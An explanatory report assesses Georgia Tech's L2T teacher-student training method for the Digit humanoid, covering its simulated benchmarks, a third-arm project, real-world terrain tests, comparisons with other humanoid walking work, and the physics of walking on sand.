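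The combination would save far less time than L2T saved on Digit. If the teacher and the student each took 15 minutes to train, training them together would save at most 15 minutes. Seo and colleagues found that simulation often becomes the bottleneck on uneven ground, so the saving would be largest for robots and terrain that are slow to simulate, as Digit is.

The student's memory would make a version that learns from old samples harder to build. Each old sample contains what an earlier version of the student had stored in memory, which differs from what the current network would have stored. Before learning from an old sample, the student would have to reprocess the observations leading up to it, which takes extra computation.

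## Does the method work on other robots and other tasks?

Georgia Tech describes L2T as generic, meaning it should also work for robots with other bodies and for tasks other than walking. Nothing in the algorithm is specific to legs. Many robot tasks meet its requirements, which are a reward, a teacher that can learn the task by trial and error, and a simulator that provides both the full state and the robot's own readings at every time step.

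Published tests of L2T cover only a few other robots and tasks. Wu and colleagues tested it only on Digit in their accepted 2025 paper. The other evidence comes from their 2024 preprint, which used only simulated robots, and from a 2026 project in which the same laboratory gave Digit a third arm.

### Simulated runners

In 2024, Wu and colleagues used a standard set of test robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots included Ant, which has four legs, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane. HalfCheetah has just six motors, and a policy can learn to make it run in about a million samples, compared with 500 million for Digit.

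The student received the same measurements as the teacher, but with random errors:

$$o_i = s_i + \alpha\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-|s_i|,\, |s_i|)$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the main setting, a joint angle of 0.50 radians could reach the student as anything from 0.30 to 0.70. This is a milder handicap than Digit's student has on stairs, because the student could at least roughly measure everything the teacher knew. The 2024 tests therefore give little evidence of how well the method works when some facts are completely hidden from the student.

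Wu's team trained each teacher and student together on a million samples. They then had a new student copy the finished teacher in a conventional second stage. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the new student needed another million samples, so the two stages took two million. L2T needed half as many samples, as it later did on Digit.

The team also varied the noise on HalfCheetah. The scores below are total rewards for a run, mostly for forward speed:

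| Noise $\alpha$ | Teacher | Student | Student's score as a share of the teacher's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 7,865 | 7,435 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 7,929 | 7,197 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 7,912 | 6,735 | 85% |
| 0.4 | 8,840 | 5,896 | 67% |

The last row exaggerates the decline. In this version of L2T, the teacher's readings had no noise and the student couldn't affect the teacher, so $\alpha$ should not change the teacher's score. The teacher's jump to 8,840 is probably luck. The student's score would be 75% of a more typical teacher score of 7,900.

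The student's score still fell by a fifth between the lowest and highest noise levels. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because noise destroys information. A student with a memory might have lost less, since the errors were new at every time step and would partly cancel if it combined several readings. Wu's team didn't publish scores for a two-stage student at each noise level, so it's unclear whether joint training made the loss worse.

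The variation in the teacher's score also weakens the 2024 finding about loss functions. The two versions of the imitation loss scored 6,662 and 6,687, the critic-based loss scored 6,722, and the best combination scored 6,735. These scores differ by about 1%, while the teacher's score varied by 12% between runs that should have been equivalent. The apparent conflict with the later result on Digit, where imitation alone did best, may therefore be due to chance.

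### Cassie

Wu and colleagues ran a harder test in a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot with ten motors, also made by Agility Robotics. They rewarded the policy for matching the joint angles, centre of mass and pelvis orientation in a single recording of Cassie walking under a controller trained earlier. They set the sensor noise to 0.1. Training took five million samples and about four hours on a desktop PC.

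A second version used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the recording. Both versions matched the recorded expert, which scored 447. With the hand-written reward, the student reached 479 and its teacher 452. With the inferred reward, the student reached 455 and its teacher 461. But these are the highest scores recorded, not averages, so they favour lucky runs. That may be why one student outscored its teacher despite having worse information.

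L2T saved a smaller share of the samples on Cassie. A student trained separately to copy the finished teacher first reached the expert's level after about one million samples and became steady after 2.5 million. If the teacher needs $N_t$ samples and a separate student needs $N_s$, joint training saves

$$\frac{N_s}{N_t + N_s}$$

of the total. With five million samples for the teacher, that is between 17% and 33%. Wu's team puts the saving at 12–25% without showing the calculation.

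L2T's saving reaches half only when a student trained separately would need as many samples as the teacher. On Cassie, the student learned to copy a walk much faster than the teacher learned one from scratch, so the saving was less than half. At the speed of the original run, L2T saved between 48 minutes and two hours.

Joint training on Cassie also depended on raising the student's sensor noise gradually. The inverse reinforcement learning student scored 455 with the gradual increase, but 223 with the full 10% noise from the start. The teacher scored 461 in both cases. The student probably did worse because it was copying a teacher that kept changing, and the noise made those changes harder to follow. For Digit, Wu and colleagues describe gradual increases in terrain difficulty and in the student's share of the actions, but not in noise. Anyone applying L2T to a new robot may have to test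 which of these gradual increases it needs.

The 2024 experiments also didn't test a simple alternative, which is to save the teacher's records, finish training the teacher, and then have it supply the right action for every saved observation. The student would need no new simulation and would copy an expert from the start. Wu and colleagues considered a related idea, training the student on saved records by reinforcement learning, and conjectured that it would do no better than L2T, but they didn't test that either. Testing the first alternative would show whether the teacher and student need to train at the same time or whether keeping the records is enough. L2T would still have a practical advantage on Digit, where saving 500 million records of about 700 numbers each would take roughly 1.4 terabytes.

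### A third arm

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues used the later version of L2T, in which the student chooses some of the actions. They attached an 83-centimetre arm with four joints and a gripper to Digit's neck or back. The arm weighs more than four kilograms, nearly a tenth of the robot's weight, so moving it shifts the robot's balance. The controller has to coordinate 24 motors instead of 20.

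Digit used its third arm to take an object from a high shelf and hand it to a seated person. It pushed a door open while carrying a box in its other two. It helped a person carry a table while the third arm kept a yoga ball from rolling off. It also braced both ordinary hands against a wall and reached around it with the third.

These tasks go well beyond walking at a commanded speed, so they support the claim that L2T works on other tasks. But the team trained separate controllers for different tasks, whereas it used one controller on every surface in the walking experiments.

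Recordings of people can't show a robot what to do with a third arm, so Liu's team calculated the movements with a technique called trajectory optimisation. The designers specify where the hands and feet should go and when they should touch something. A solver then looks for motor torques that minimise

$$\sum_{k}\left(\|y_k - \hat{y}_k\|_Q^2 + \|u_k\|_R^2\right)$$

Here $y_k$ contains the positions at step $k$, $\hat{y}_k$ the targets and $u_k$ the torques. The weights $Q$ and $R$ set how much accuracy matters compared with effort. The solution must also obey the equations of motion and stay within the limits on joints, torques and friction.

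This produces a complete whole-body movement, but it assumes the robot and the floor behave exactly as calculated. The policy learns to follow the movement even when they behave differently, because it trains with randomised physics and earns rewards for staying close to the plan. One reward for hand and foot position is $\exp(-20d^2)$, where $d$ is the position error in metres. A 10-centimetre error still earns 82% of the maximum reward, while a 30-centimetre error earns 17%.

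The teacher receives 554 numbers at each step and the student 444. The teacher's extra 110 include the robot's exact position, the planned movement of its body and the strength of its motors. The teacher gets no map of the ground, so it has much less private information than in the walking experiments and should be easier for the student to copy. The student's input includes a short history of joint positions and commands, which replaces the recurrent network.

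The student's share of the actions rises during training, as before. Liu and colleagues refer readers to their supplement for the schedule, but the supplement omits it, along with the weight on the imitation loss and the total number of samples. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 20% limit from the walking experiments also worked here.

### Up to 35 per cent

In Liu's comparison with single-policy PPO, the PPO policy received the student's observations and only its critic received privileged information. The results are averages over all the tasks:

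| Measure | PPO | L2T student | Mean improvement per task | Largest improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total reward (teacher = 1) | 0.916 | 0.964 | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| Position error of hands and feet | 124.1 mm | 113.3 mm | 11.2% | 32.6% |
| Joint-angle error | 0.053 rad | 0.048 rad | 8.6% | 35.0% |

In the main text, Liu and colleagues write that L2T reduces tracking error by up to 35% with the same training budget. That figure is the reduction in joint-angle error on the task where L2T helped most. On average, L2T brought the joints about 0.3 degrees closer to the plan and the hands and feet about a centimetre closer. On some tasks, its errors were larger than PPO's.

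The table lists an average improvement of 11.2%, but the average position errors differ by only 8.7%. The figures don't match because Liu's team calculated a percentage for each task and then averaged the percentages, so a task with small errors counts as much as one with large errors. For example, if one error falls from 200 to 190 millimetres and another from 50 to 40, the average improvement is 12.5%, although the total error falls by 8%.

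The team trained each policy only once per task, so the best result is the one most likely to be partly due to luck. If L2T made no real difference and chance alone changed each task's result with a standard deviation of 15%, the best of ten tasks would still show an improvement of about 23% on average. The mean over all tasks is more reliable because good and bad luck partly cancel, and it suggests a modest advantage for L2T.

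However, that advantage is over a method with no teacher. Liu's comparison doesn't include a two-stage student or L2T without mixing, so it doesn't test whether joint training saves samples on the new tasks or whether the student's own actions improve the result.

The L2T controllers worked on the real robot without further training, which matters more for practical use than a one-centimetre difference in simulation. The team documented the hardware tasks with videos and movement measurements but gave no success rates, so it's hard to judge how reliable the controllers were.

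For three tasks, the team added a separate network that used camera images to choose targets for the hands and feet. The L2T student then moved the body to reach them. This lets a robot use cameras without adding images, which take a lot of computation, to L2T's training. It wouldn't help a policy that has to react to images fifty times a second, but many tasks with shelves and boxes don't require that.

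### Has anyone else used it?

Feiyang Wu built L2T into the third-arm project himself, according to Liu and colleagues, so the project doesn't show whether a team without L2T's inventor could make it work. A limited search of preprints found no group outside Georgia Tech that had used or reproduced L2T. The search didn't include a citation index, so it may have missed such a group.

Other groups have published similar ideas. *VAIC* (2026) describes a controller for humanoids that handle objects. In its first training stage, a student copies the teacher's actions on the teacher's own samples while the teacher is still learning, much as in the 2024 version of L2T. The student's camera input is all zeros at this stage, so no images have to be computed. LimX researchers describe a successive training scheme that is also similar in *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base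 Terrain Reconstruction*. Both papers make the general approach more credible, but their methods differ too much from L2T to count as reproductions.

Reproducing L2T would be difficult without the code. In the accepted paper, Wu and colleagues refer readers to "our code" for details of the rewards but give no address. Their project page has videos and a citation but no visible link to code. Ernst lists "Learn-to-Teach (L2T) on GitHub" as further reading, but GitHub also hosts the project page, so the link may lead there. Web searches found no public repository.

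An outside group could start from the Digit walking examples listed in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Isaac Lab. It would still have to write the code that trains the teacher and student together, and guess the motor gains, the randomisation ranges and how long to keep old records.

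## What did the robot do on real ground?

Wu and colleagues tested the finished controller around a university campus and in the laboratory, and documented the tests mainly with photographs and videos. These show Digit staying upright on many kinds of ground, but give much less information about how reliably it does so.

Wu and colleagues had Digit walk outdoors on paved walkways, wooden bridges, gravel paths, grass hills and beach volleyball courts. Rain had soaked the hills, so the grass and the soil under it gave way when a foot landed. The volleyball courts were loose sand, which the team had neither trained nor calibrated the robot for. The project's videos also show Digit on rocky ground, on a football field, in indoor corridors and on concrete in a strong wind.

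In another test, Digit stepped in place in a crate of gravel. It sometimes hit the edge of the crate with its foot, but recovered and kept stepping. This tests whether the robot can find footing on loose stones, but not whether it can walk across them. Digit also climbed two steps, one 7 centimetres high and the other 9. Wu's team calls these high stairs, though the steps in most buildings are about twice as high.

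The team then tried to upset the robot's balance. Someone pushed it with a stick from the front and from behind while it walked, and it kept its gait. A sudden pull on a harness disturbed the robot more, and it changed its movements to compensate. One video shows it walking with a payload.

The table compares each test with the simulated training ground, which was rigid everywhere:

| Test | Anything like it in training? |
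|---|---|
| Walkways, concrete, indoor corridors | Yes, flat ground |
| Wooden bridges | Partly: flat ground, but no boards that bend |
| Football field | Partly: flat ground, but no turf |
| Rain-soaked grass hills | Partly: slopes, but no wet soil or grass |
| Beach volleyball court | No sand |
| Gravel paths and a gravel hill | Partly: flat ground and slopes, but no loose stones |
| Rocky ground | Partly: stairs and stepping stones, but no natural rock |
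| Stepping in place in a crate of gravel | No loose stones |
| Steps of 7 and 9 cm | Yes, stairs |
| Poppy seeds on a whiteboard | Partly: varied friction, but no rolling grains |
| Strong wind | Partly: outside forces on the body |
| Payload | Yes, extra mass on the body |
| Pushes with a stick, pulls on a harness | Yes, random pushes and outside forces |

The entry for poppy seeds depends on whether friction really varied in training, which the team's own descriptions leave unclear.

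Some news reports exaggerated how unfamiliar the terrain was. Finance.ua, citing Interesting Engineering, reported that the robot had encountered none of it in training, including slopes and stairs, but the simulator had included both. Georgia Tech claimed more narrowly, and correctly, that the controller worked even on some surfaces left out of training. The controller mostly faced new materials rather than new ground shapes.

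### Poppy seeds on a whiteboard

For the slippery test, Wu's team scattered poppy seeds over a whiteboard. The seeds can roll between the robot's foot and the smooth board, so the foot has very little grip. Digit walked across without visible shaking when it used the L2T controller, but failed to get across with the controller that Agility Robotics supplies with the robot. Zhao, whose laboratory owns the robot, told the university that L2T performed better than even the manufacturer's controller.

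Wu and colleagues don't identify the version of Agility's controller, but it was probably a model-based one, which doesn't learn by trial and error. According to Agility Robotics, such a controller uses a simplified physics model, run on the robot's own computer, to calculate where the next foot should go to keep the robot balanced. It then calculates the torque that each joint needs. In late 2024, the company wrote that it used this approach in many cases.

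Researchers at Oregon State University, who also describe the manufacturer's controller as model-based, tested it on a Digit V3 (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*). When told to walk at 1 metre per second for ten seconds, it averaged 0.74. When it turned on the spot for 30 seconds, it drifted by up to 2 metres, far more than their learned controllers. But it used less energy per metre than the learned controllers, which stamped their feet. So whether a learned controller is better depends on what is measured, and Wu's team published a side-by-side comparison for only one surface.

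The controller on the whiteboard may also have had a learned component. In March 2025, a few months before the journal accepted the L2T paper, Agility Robotics (2025) announced in *Agility Robotics Expands Relationship with NVIDIA* that reinforcement learning had already improved how Digit recovers its footing after a push or a bump.

Agility's engineers had described the weakness that the poppy seeds exposed. A model-based controller needs the physics, including the ground's friction, described in advance. The engineers wrote that Digit often loses its footing in situations they can't model well, such as when its feet slip unexpectedly, and that a controller trained by reinforcement learning recovered much better. The whiteboard test may therefore show an advantage of learned controllers in general rather than of L2T in particular.

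The comparison is also out of date, because Agility has since released its own learned controller. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, dated 28 August 2025 on the company's news page, *The Latest From Agility*, describes it. Like L2T's student, the controller is an LSTM network with fewer than a million adjustable weights that learned entirely in simulation and runs on the real robot without further training. But its training covered decades of simulated time and took three or four days. Two decades would be about 60 times the 116 days of walking that L2T needed. The controller also has a different job, moving Digit's hands and torso to chosen positions while the legs step as needed to keep the robot upright.

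Agility also still uses model-based control. In October 2025, Agility Robotics' *Digit's Next Steps* described a new navigation system that plans the path with the fewest steps. A model-predictive controller, which repeatedly calculates the robot's movements a short way ahead, then follows that path closely. This suits a warehouse, where the floor is flat and known and the robot has to turn in narrow spaces with a load. By November 2025, Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers in commercial use. Neither Agility nor Wu's team has published a test of the newer controllers on poppy seeds or sand.

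In 2026 Agility Robotics announced a successor, Digit 5, with a new leg design and 40% more payload, in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. It is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, and early customers should get it in the first half of 2027, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Digit 5 weighs more than twice as much as the robot that crossed the sand, so an L2T controller for it would need a new robot model and new training.

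### Twelve terrains and "high success"

Wu and colleagues write that Digit crossed "12+" real-world terrains with "high success". They don't report how many times they tried each surface, how often the robot fell, or how far or how fast it walked. They also don't give the depth of the sand, the steepness of the hills, the weight of the payload or the force of the pushes. Their plots of walking speed and direction appear among the simulation results.

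The number twelve depends on how finely one divides the surfaces. The paper and the videos include gravel in three settings (a path, a hill and a crate) and grass in three (level ground, a wet hill and a football field). Those six, plus paved walkways, corridors, bridges, rocks, sand, steps and the whiteboard, make thirteen. Counting gravel and grass once each leaves nine. The claim is best read as a list of places where the robot walked successfully at least once.

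The team reports "high success" but gives no trial counts, so the phrase can't describe a measured rate. The team also writes that the policy matches the teacher's robustness, but the teacher can't run on a real robot, so that comparison must come from simulation.

The number of trials matters because a few successes are compatible with a high failure rate. If the robot falls on a given surface with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least one time in twenty is

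$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After one successful crossing, a failure rate as high as 95% can't be ruled out at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 45% after five successes in a row, 26% after ten and 14% after twenty. A video of one crossing therefore shows that Digit can cross the sand, but it could still fall on most attempts. Teams also choose which videos to publish, so a good clip may be one of several attempts. Digit may not have fallen often, but the published evidence can't rule it out.

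Wu's team followed common practice here. Van Marum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of research on two-legged walking relied on videos and reported no repeatable measurements from real robots.

The team's push tests show why measurements matter. They hung a weight from magnets and tied it by a rope to Digit, so that it pulled the robot with a known force for a fixed time. With one of the learned controllers, Digit withstood some strong sideways pulls but fell over in weaker ones. Someone giving the robot a few pushes with a stick could easily miss this weakness. The team then changed the pushes in training to resemble the test, and the new controller passed every trial, including half-second pulls of 258 newtons, more than half the robot's weight.

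They tested Digit standing still, while Wu's team pushed it as it walked, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the same device would work on a walking robot, and its parts are inexpensive.

### Was this new for a large humanoid?

Before Wu told Georgia Tech that agile walking on such ground "really hasn't been proven" for "this bulky, very tall humanoid robot", a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had done much of it with the same kind of robot. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024) describes five hikes that the team's Digit completed near Berkeley, totalling about 4.3 miles (6.9 kilometres). The team ran the outdoor tests over about two weeks from mid-May 2024, using a single controller without cameras.

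The robot's longest hike was 1.2 miles (1.9 kilometres) on the Inspiration Trail, over rutted ground and through high grass. The Lower Fire Trail hike was 0.83 miles (1.3 kilometres) and climbed 195 feet (59 metres) over rough, rocky ground. On the 0.8-mile Scotts Peak Trail, the robot went down a steep slope and then through a forest where water and mud covered parts of the path. The remaining hikes, on the Panoramic and Belgum trails, included a very steep climb over loose rock on one and soft mud and strong wind on the other.

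The Berkeley team also had Digit walk up and down some of the steepest streets in San Francisco, with grades of up to 31%, or about 17 degrees, and turn on the slope. Their controller, like L2T's, had trained only on rigid simulated ground, yet Digit crossed mud, wood chips and loose sand with it.

So Wu's remark was wrong about the field by the time the humanoid version of L2T appeared. It may reflect his team's doubts when they started, and "agile" has no agreed measure. The L2T paper doesn't claim to be first. It cites the Berkeley paper, but as an example of learning from recorded movement rather than as an earlier success on difficult ground.

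The Berkeley hikes are also stronger evidence of endurance than anything published for L2T, because a robot that fell often would struggle to cover several kilometres of trail. Radosavovic and colleagues report that the robot completed every hike, but their descriptions of the hikes don't include how many times it fell or needed help, so they don't establish a failure rate.

L2T gets a similar result in a different way, possibly with less training. The Berkeley controller first learned to predict recorded walking on flat ground, then trained by reinforcement learning on uneven terrain with about 100 million samples, a fifth of what L2T used. But most of the recordings came from an earlier controller that had trained for more than a billion steps. Counting those steps, L2T used less than half as much simulated experience as the Berkeley controller. L2T also started from scratch, so a team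 without an earlier walking controller could use it.

### Steeper slopes and softer ground in 2026

Later teams have reported more measurements. In *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 climb two grass slopes without any terrain sensors. The steeper slope averaged 32.1 degrees, almost twice the angle of the San Francisco streets, and measurements at single points on the grass reached 36.4 degrees. The robot also walked on asphalt and on a wavy slope, both wet from rain.

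Their method is designed for slopes. The first stage of training rewards the robot for balancing relative to the slope it stands on rather than to level ground. The second stage rewards it for pushing mainly from the hips uphill and braking with the knees downhill. On a simulated track with 30-degree slopes, the robot succeeded 77% of the time. Three other controllers, including one that did have terrain sensors, never finished the track.

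The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, smaller than Digit, so the result doesn't show what a bulkier robot can do. Chen's team reports angles for the outdoor slopes but no success rates. Still, another team could use those angles to test a robot on a similar slope, which isn't possible with Wu's grass hills because their angles weren't measured.

Soft ground is a more direct comparison with L2T. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tac4Loco*, fitted a G1 with insoles containing 60 pressure sensors per foot, and compared it with a G1 that sensed only its own joints and motion. Neither used a camera. They made ten attempts at each test:

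| Test | Body sensors only | With pressure insoles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stepping off the edge of a 9° ramp | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Walking sideways up a 9° ramp | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Up a 15° ramp, then down a 9° ramp | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| From flat ground onto foam | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| From a ramp onto foam | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first difference could be due to chance, since two equally good controllers would show a gap as large as 7 versus 10 about one time in five. The other differences are too large to be due to chance.

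Neither controller had trained on foam, just as L2T's had not trained on sand. When the robot without insoles put part of its foot on the foam, the surface sank under the load and the robot often fell. Not every learned controller can cross unfamiliar soft ground, so L2T's walk on the volleyball court is a real achievement even if it happened only once. But unlike sand, foam springs back, so these results don't predict how often Digit would fall on sand.

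The robot with insoles also walked on a gravel road for about five minutes. Wu's team gives no duration for Digit's walks on gravel.

Wu and colleagues don't report whether Digit, trained with L2T, can stand up again after a fall. Any robot that works outdoors will sometimes fall, whatever its controller. *STEP* (2026) and most other walking tests stop when the robot falls, but *UniReLo* (2026) describes a humanoid that used a single policy to get up and keep walking on grass, gravel and a 15-degree slope.

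### What a robot can't do without cameras

L2T's controller can respond to a step or a soft patch only after a foot touches it. That is often early enough to correct the robot's balance before the next footstep.

At a gap, the joint readings would change too late to help. At half a metre per second, Digit's steps are about 17 centimetres long, so one foot would come down inside a 70-centimetre gap, and the robot would already be falling by the time the readings changed. To get across, it would need to lengthen its stride before reaching the edge, but it couldn't determine when to do so from its readings.

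In *CAP* (2026), a Unitree G1 used a depth camera to cross stairs, a raised platform, a gap and a course of mixed terrain. With a clear view, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, five on each. With the camera fully covered, it still crossed the stairs five times out of five but failed every attempt at the other three. The controller had been trained to cope with poor images, so it probably didn't fail just because a blank image disrupted it.

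Stairs are easier because they are regular and each step is low enough for a raised foot to clear. Radosavovic and colleagues were more pessimistic, and listed stairs with stepping stones as terrain that requires vision. They pointed out that a robot without cameras can step over a kerb only by luck or after bumping into it. The 7- and 9-centimetre steps that Digit climbed when trained with L2T are about as high as a low kerb.

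Stepping stones are harder because the robot has to choose where to put each foot. L2T's simulator included some, but Wu's team hasn't shown the real robot on them. Humanoids with cameras now cross them reliably. *STEP* reports success in all 20 attempts on randomly placed stones, all 20 on a 40-centimetre platform and 18 of 20 across a 70-centimetre gap. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid crossed a 90-centimetre gap and later walked 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park for over 40 minutes without a misstep.

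Longer courses are harder to complete, even for robots with cameras. In *RPL* (2026), a G1 tried ten times to complete a course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones, and a single misstep ended the attempt. It succeeded six times, walking about 200 metres each time. The researchers report that the stones ended two of the other attempts, the stairs one and the payload one. Another team can learn more from these results than from a video of the best run.

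Without cameras, Digit also can't avoid obstacles on its own. L2T's policy only follows speed and direction commands, so on campus a person or another system had to steer the robot away from trees, benches and people. Adding a camera to the steering system would solve this without changing the walking controller, but it wouldn't help the controller place the robot's feet.

Outdoors, tall grass can hide the ground from a camera or show up in the depth image as a solid surface, and a camera on the front of a robot can't help much when it walks backwards. *STEP* tested a robot walking backwards up and down stairs with 15-centimetre steps. The robot completed all 20 trials without a view of what was behind it. It could still see the steps it had just left, but it had to feel for the next one with its foot, as Digit does.

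## Why could a policy trained on hard ground walk on sand?

Sand supports a foot only after the foot has sunk into it. L2T's simulator had only rigid floors, so the simulated feet never sank. Digit still walked across a sand volleyball court, most likely because it walked fairly slowly and the sand was firm enough to act mostly like a rigid floor. Several features of its training and its legs may also have helped, but nobody has tested them separately.

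### Solid, then liquid, then solid again

Dry sand is a granular medium, meaning it consists of loose grains that resist a foot only by pressing and rubbing against each other. Deeper grains resist more because the weight of the grains above presses them together harder. When a foot pushes harder than the top layer can resist, the grains flow aside and the foot sinks until the resistance equals the load. The sand then supports the foot like a solid, but a harder push or a push in a new direction can make the grains flow again.

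A robot with the wrong gait can get stuck on sand that would hold it if it walked differently. In *Sensitive dependence of the motion of a legged robot on granular media* (2009), Li, Umbanhowar and colleagues ran SandBot, a 2.3-kilogram robot with six legs, along a track of poppy seeds. Its legs were C-shaped and turned like wheels. The team blew air through the seeds to pack them more loosely or more tightly.

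SandBot ran at about 60 centimetres per second on hard ground, but at only about 2 centimetres per second on the seeds with the same leg settings. Daniel Goldman, who led the research at Georgia Tech, recalled in Scientific American's *Walkabout* that the robot "spun its limbs and buried itself". The team then changed the timing so that the two sets of three legs no longer pushed at the same time, and SandBot reached 30 centimetres per second.

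SandBot's speed still depended heavily on how tightly the seeds were packed. With its legs turning about two and a half times a second, it moved at 20 centimetres per second when seeds filled 63.3% of the space, but at only 2 centimetres per second when they filled 60%. Turning the legs faster helped up to a point, after which the robot bogged down. At about four and a half turns a second, it bogged down in every packing the team tried.

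The researchers explained this with a simple formula for how deep a leg sinks:

$$d = \frac{m}{k}\left(g + \frac{R\,\omega}{\Delta t}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the mass on one leg, $k$ the stiffness of the seeds, $g$ gravity, $R$ the radius of the leg and $\omega$ its turning rate. The seeds must support the robot and accelerate its body to the speed of the leg over a time $\Delta t$. A faster leg needs more force from the seeds, so it sinks further before they provide enough.

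With the team's average values, a very slow leg sinks 3.8 centimetres. It sinks 4.3 centimetres at two and a half turns a second and 4.7 at four and a half. SandBot can lift its belly off the seeds only if its legs sink less than 4.6 centimetres, so sinking less than a centimetre deeper can leave it stuck.

### Resistive force theory

Calculating the movement of every grain is far too slow for training a robot. Goldman's group needed 30 days of computing to simulate one second of movement on five million poppy seeds. Li, Zhang and Goldman (2013), in *A Terradynamics of Legged Locomotion on Granular Media*, cut this to ten seconds with resistive force theory. The method divides the surface of a leg into small flat pieces, estimates the force on each one, and adds the forces up:

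$$F = \int \alpha(\beta,\gamma)\,|z|\,dA$$

For each piece, $|z|$ is the depth, $dA$ the area, $\beta$ the tilt and $\gamma$ the direction of motion. The function $\alpha$ is the pressure per centimetre of depth. The researchers measured it by pushing a small metal plate through poppy seeds and glass beads at many angles. The results had nearly the same pattern in every material and differed mainly by a scaling factor $\zeta$. You can therefore calibrate the theory for a new material by pressing a flat plate straight down into it once.

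For a level foot, their fitted pattern for the upward force simplifies to

$$\alpha_z \approx \zeta\,(0.375 + 0.625\sin\gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is 90 degrees for a foot moving straight down and zero for one sliding sideways. A sliding foot therefore gets only about 38% of the support that it would get at the same depth while pressing down. To carry the same load, it would have to sink 2.7 times as deep. So slipping on sand also makes a foot sink, which doesn't happen on a slippery floor.

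The theory predicted the speed of a small six-legged robot to within 20% in nine tests out of ten. It was less accurate in two natural desert sands, where it overestimated the force on a curved leg by 35%. Li, Zhang and Goldman didn't expect it to work in mud or wet soil, where the grains stick together. They also hadn't tested it on legs moving at a metre per second or more, when the inertia of the grains dominates.

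Walking causes another difficulty, because the theory calculates force from the foot's direction of motion, and a planted foot isn't moving. Brown, Treers and Daltorio (2026), in *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand*, dealt with this by smoothing the forces from one time step to the next. They added a three-dimensional version of the theory to MuJoCo, the simulator Wu's team used in 2024. Their simulation predicted how far a six-legged robot walked and how deep its feet sank to within 7% of experiments in sand, but ran about ten times slower than MuJoCo's usual contact model.

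### How far would Digit sink?

The same theory gives a rough estimate for Digit standing still on one foot. *A Sequential MPC Approach to Reactive Planning for Bipedal Robots* (2022) gives the robot's weight as 47.9 kilograms, which is a force of 470 newtons. *Dynamic Bipedal MPC with Foot-level Obstacle Avoidance and Adjustable Step Timing* (2025) allows 10 centimetres for Digit's foot on each side of an obstacle, which suggests that the foot is about 20 centimetres long. Its width here is an assumption of 10 centimetres, for an area $A$ of 200 square centimetres. The depth is then

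$$|z| = \frac{470}{\alpha_z A}$$

with the following results for the materials that Li, Zhang and Goldman measured:

| Material | Pressure per cm of depth (N/cm³) | Estimated depth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine glass beads, loosely packed | 0.24 | 9.8 cm |
| Poppy seeds, loosely packed | 0.35 | 6.7 cm |
| Fine glass beads, closely packed | 0.40 | 5.9 cm |
| Poppy seeds, closely packed | 0.56 | 4.2 cm |

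Real sand is usually firmer than this. Both desert sands resisted the plate more than the beads and seeds did, probably because rough, angular grains lock together. Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*, use a formula in which stiffness is proportional to the density of the material and to

$$f(\mu) = 894\mu^3 - 386\mu^2 + 89\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the friction inside the material. Raising $\mu$ from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the sand about 3.5 times as stiff. In material that much stiffer than the closely packed beads, Digit would sink only 1.7 centimetres.

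A narrower foot would sink further, and so would one that lands hard. If landing briefly doubles the load, the depth doubles too.

Uneven sinking is also harder to handle than even sinking. On a rigid floor, a foot stays flat as long as the weight presses somewhere inside its sole, and a robot can balance by shifting its weight towards the toes or the heel. On sand, the side with more load sinks further. If each part of the sole sinks in proportion to the pressure on it, moving the weight forward by 2 centimetres would tilt the foot by about 20 degrees in the closely packed beads and 6 degrees in the firmer sand. A policy trained on rigid ground has learned corrections that assume almost no tilt, so the sand's firmness matters a great deal.

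### Training robots on simulated sand

Some teams simulate sand during training. In 2023 a group led by Jemin Hwangbo at the South Korean university KAIST trained a four-legged robot, RaiBo, with a model of the forces from loose grains. The model accounts for the added mass of the grains that a foot pushes in front of it. According to Eurasia Review's *RaiBo, A Versatile Robo-Dog, Runs Through Sandy Beach At 3 Meters/Sec*, the robot ran at up to 3.03 metres per second on a beach with its feet completely buried in the sand. It also turned on an air mattress without losing its balance. The team compared this controller with one that assumed rigid ground, and concluded that training has to include realistic contact with soft ground.

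RaiBo's model treated each foot as a single point of contact. That is reasonable for a small foot, but a humanoid's long sole can be deep in the sand at the toe and barely touching it at the heel. *MILD* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divided its robot's feet into 154 elements that sink separately. The robot, a two-legged EngineAI SA01 with 12 motors, was trained for about 42 hours on one graphics card. It then completed ten runs forwards and backwards at 1.2 metres per second without a failure on each of seven surfaces, including sand, grass and three grades of foam.

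Luo and colleagues also tested two methods that train only on rigid ground, including the one the Berkeley team used for its hikes with Digit. Both worked, but they used more energy than the method that trains on simulated soft ground. At 0.6 metres per second, the Berkeley method needed 28% more energy per metre and the other 73% more. The energy saving is a clearer benefit than the speed tracking. Luo's team describes its advantage as overwhelming in both, but in its own simulated speed tests, the Berkeley method followed the commanded speed as closely at 0.3 metres per second and more closely at 0.6.

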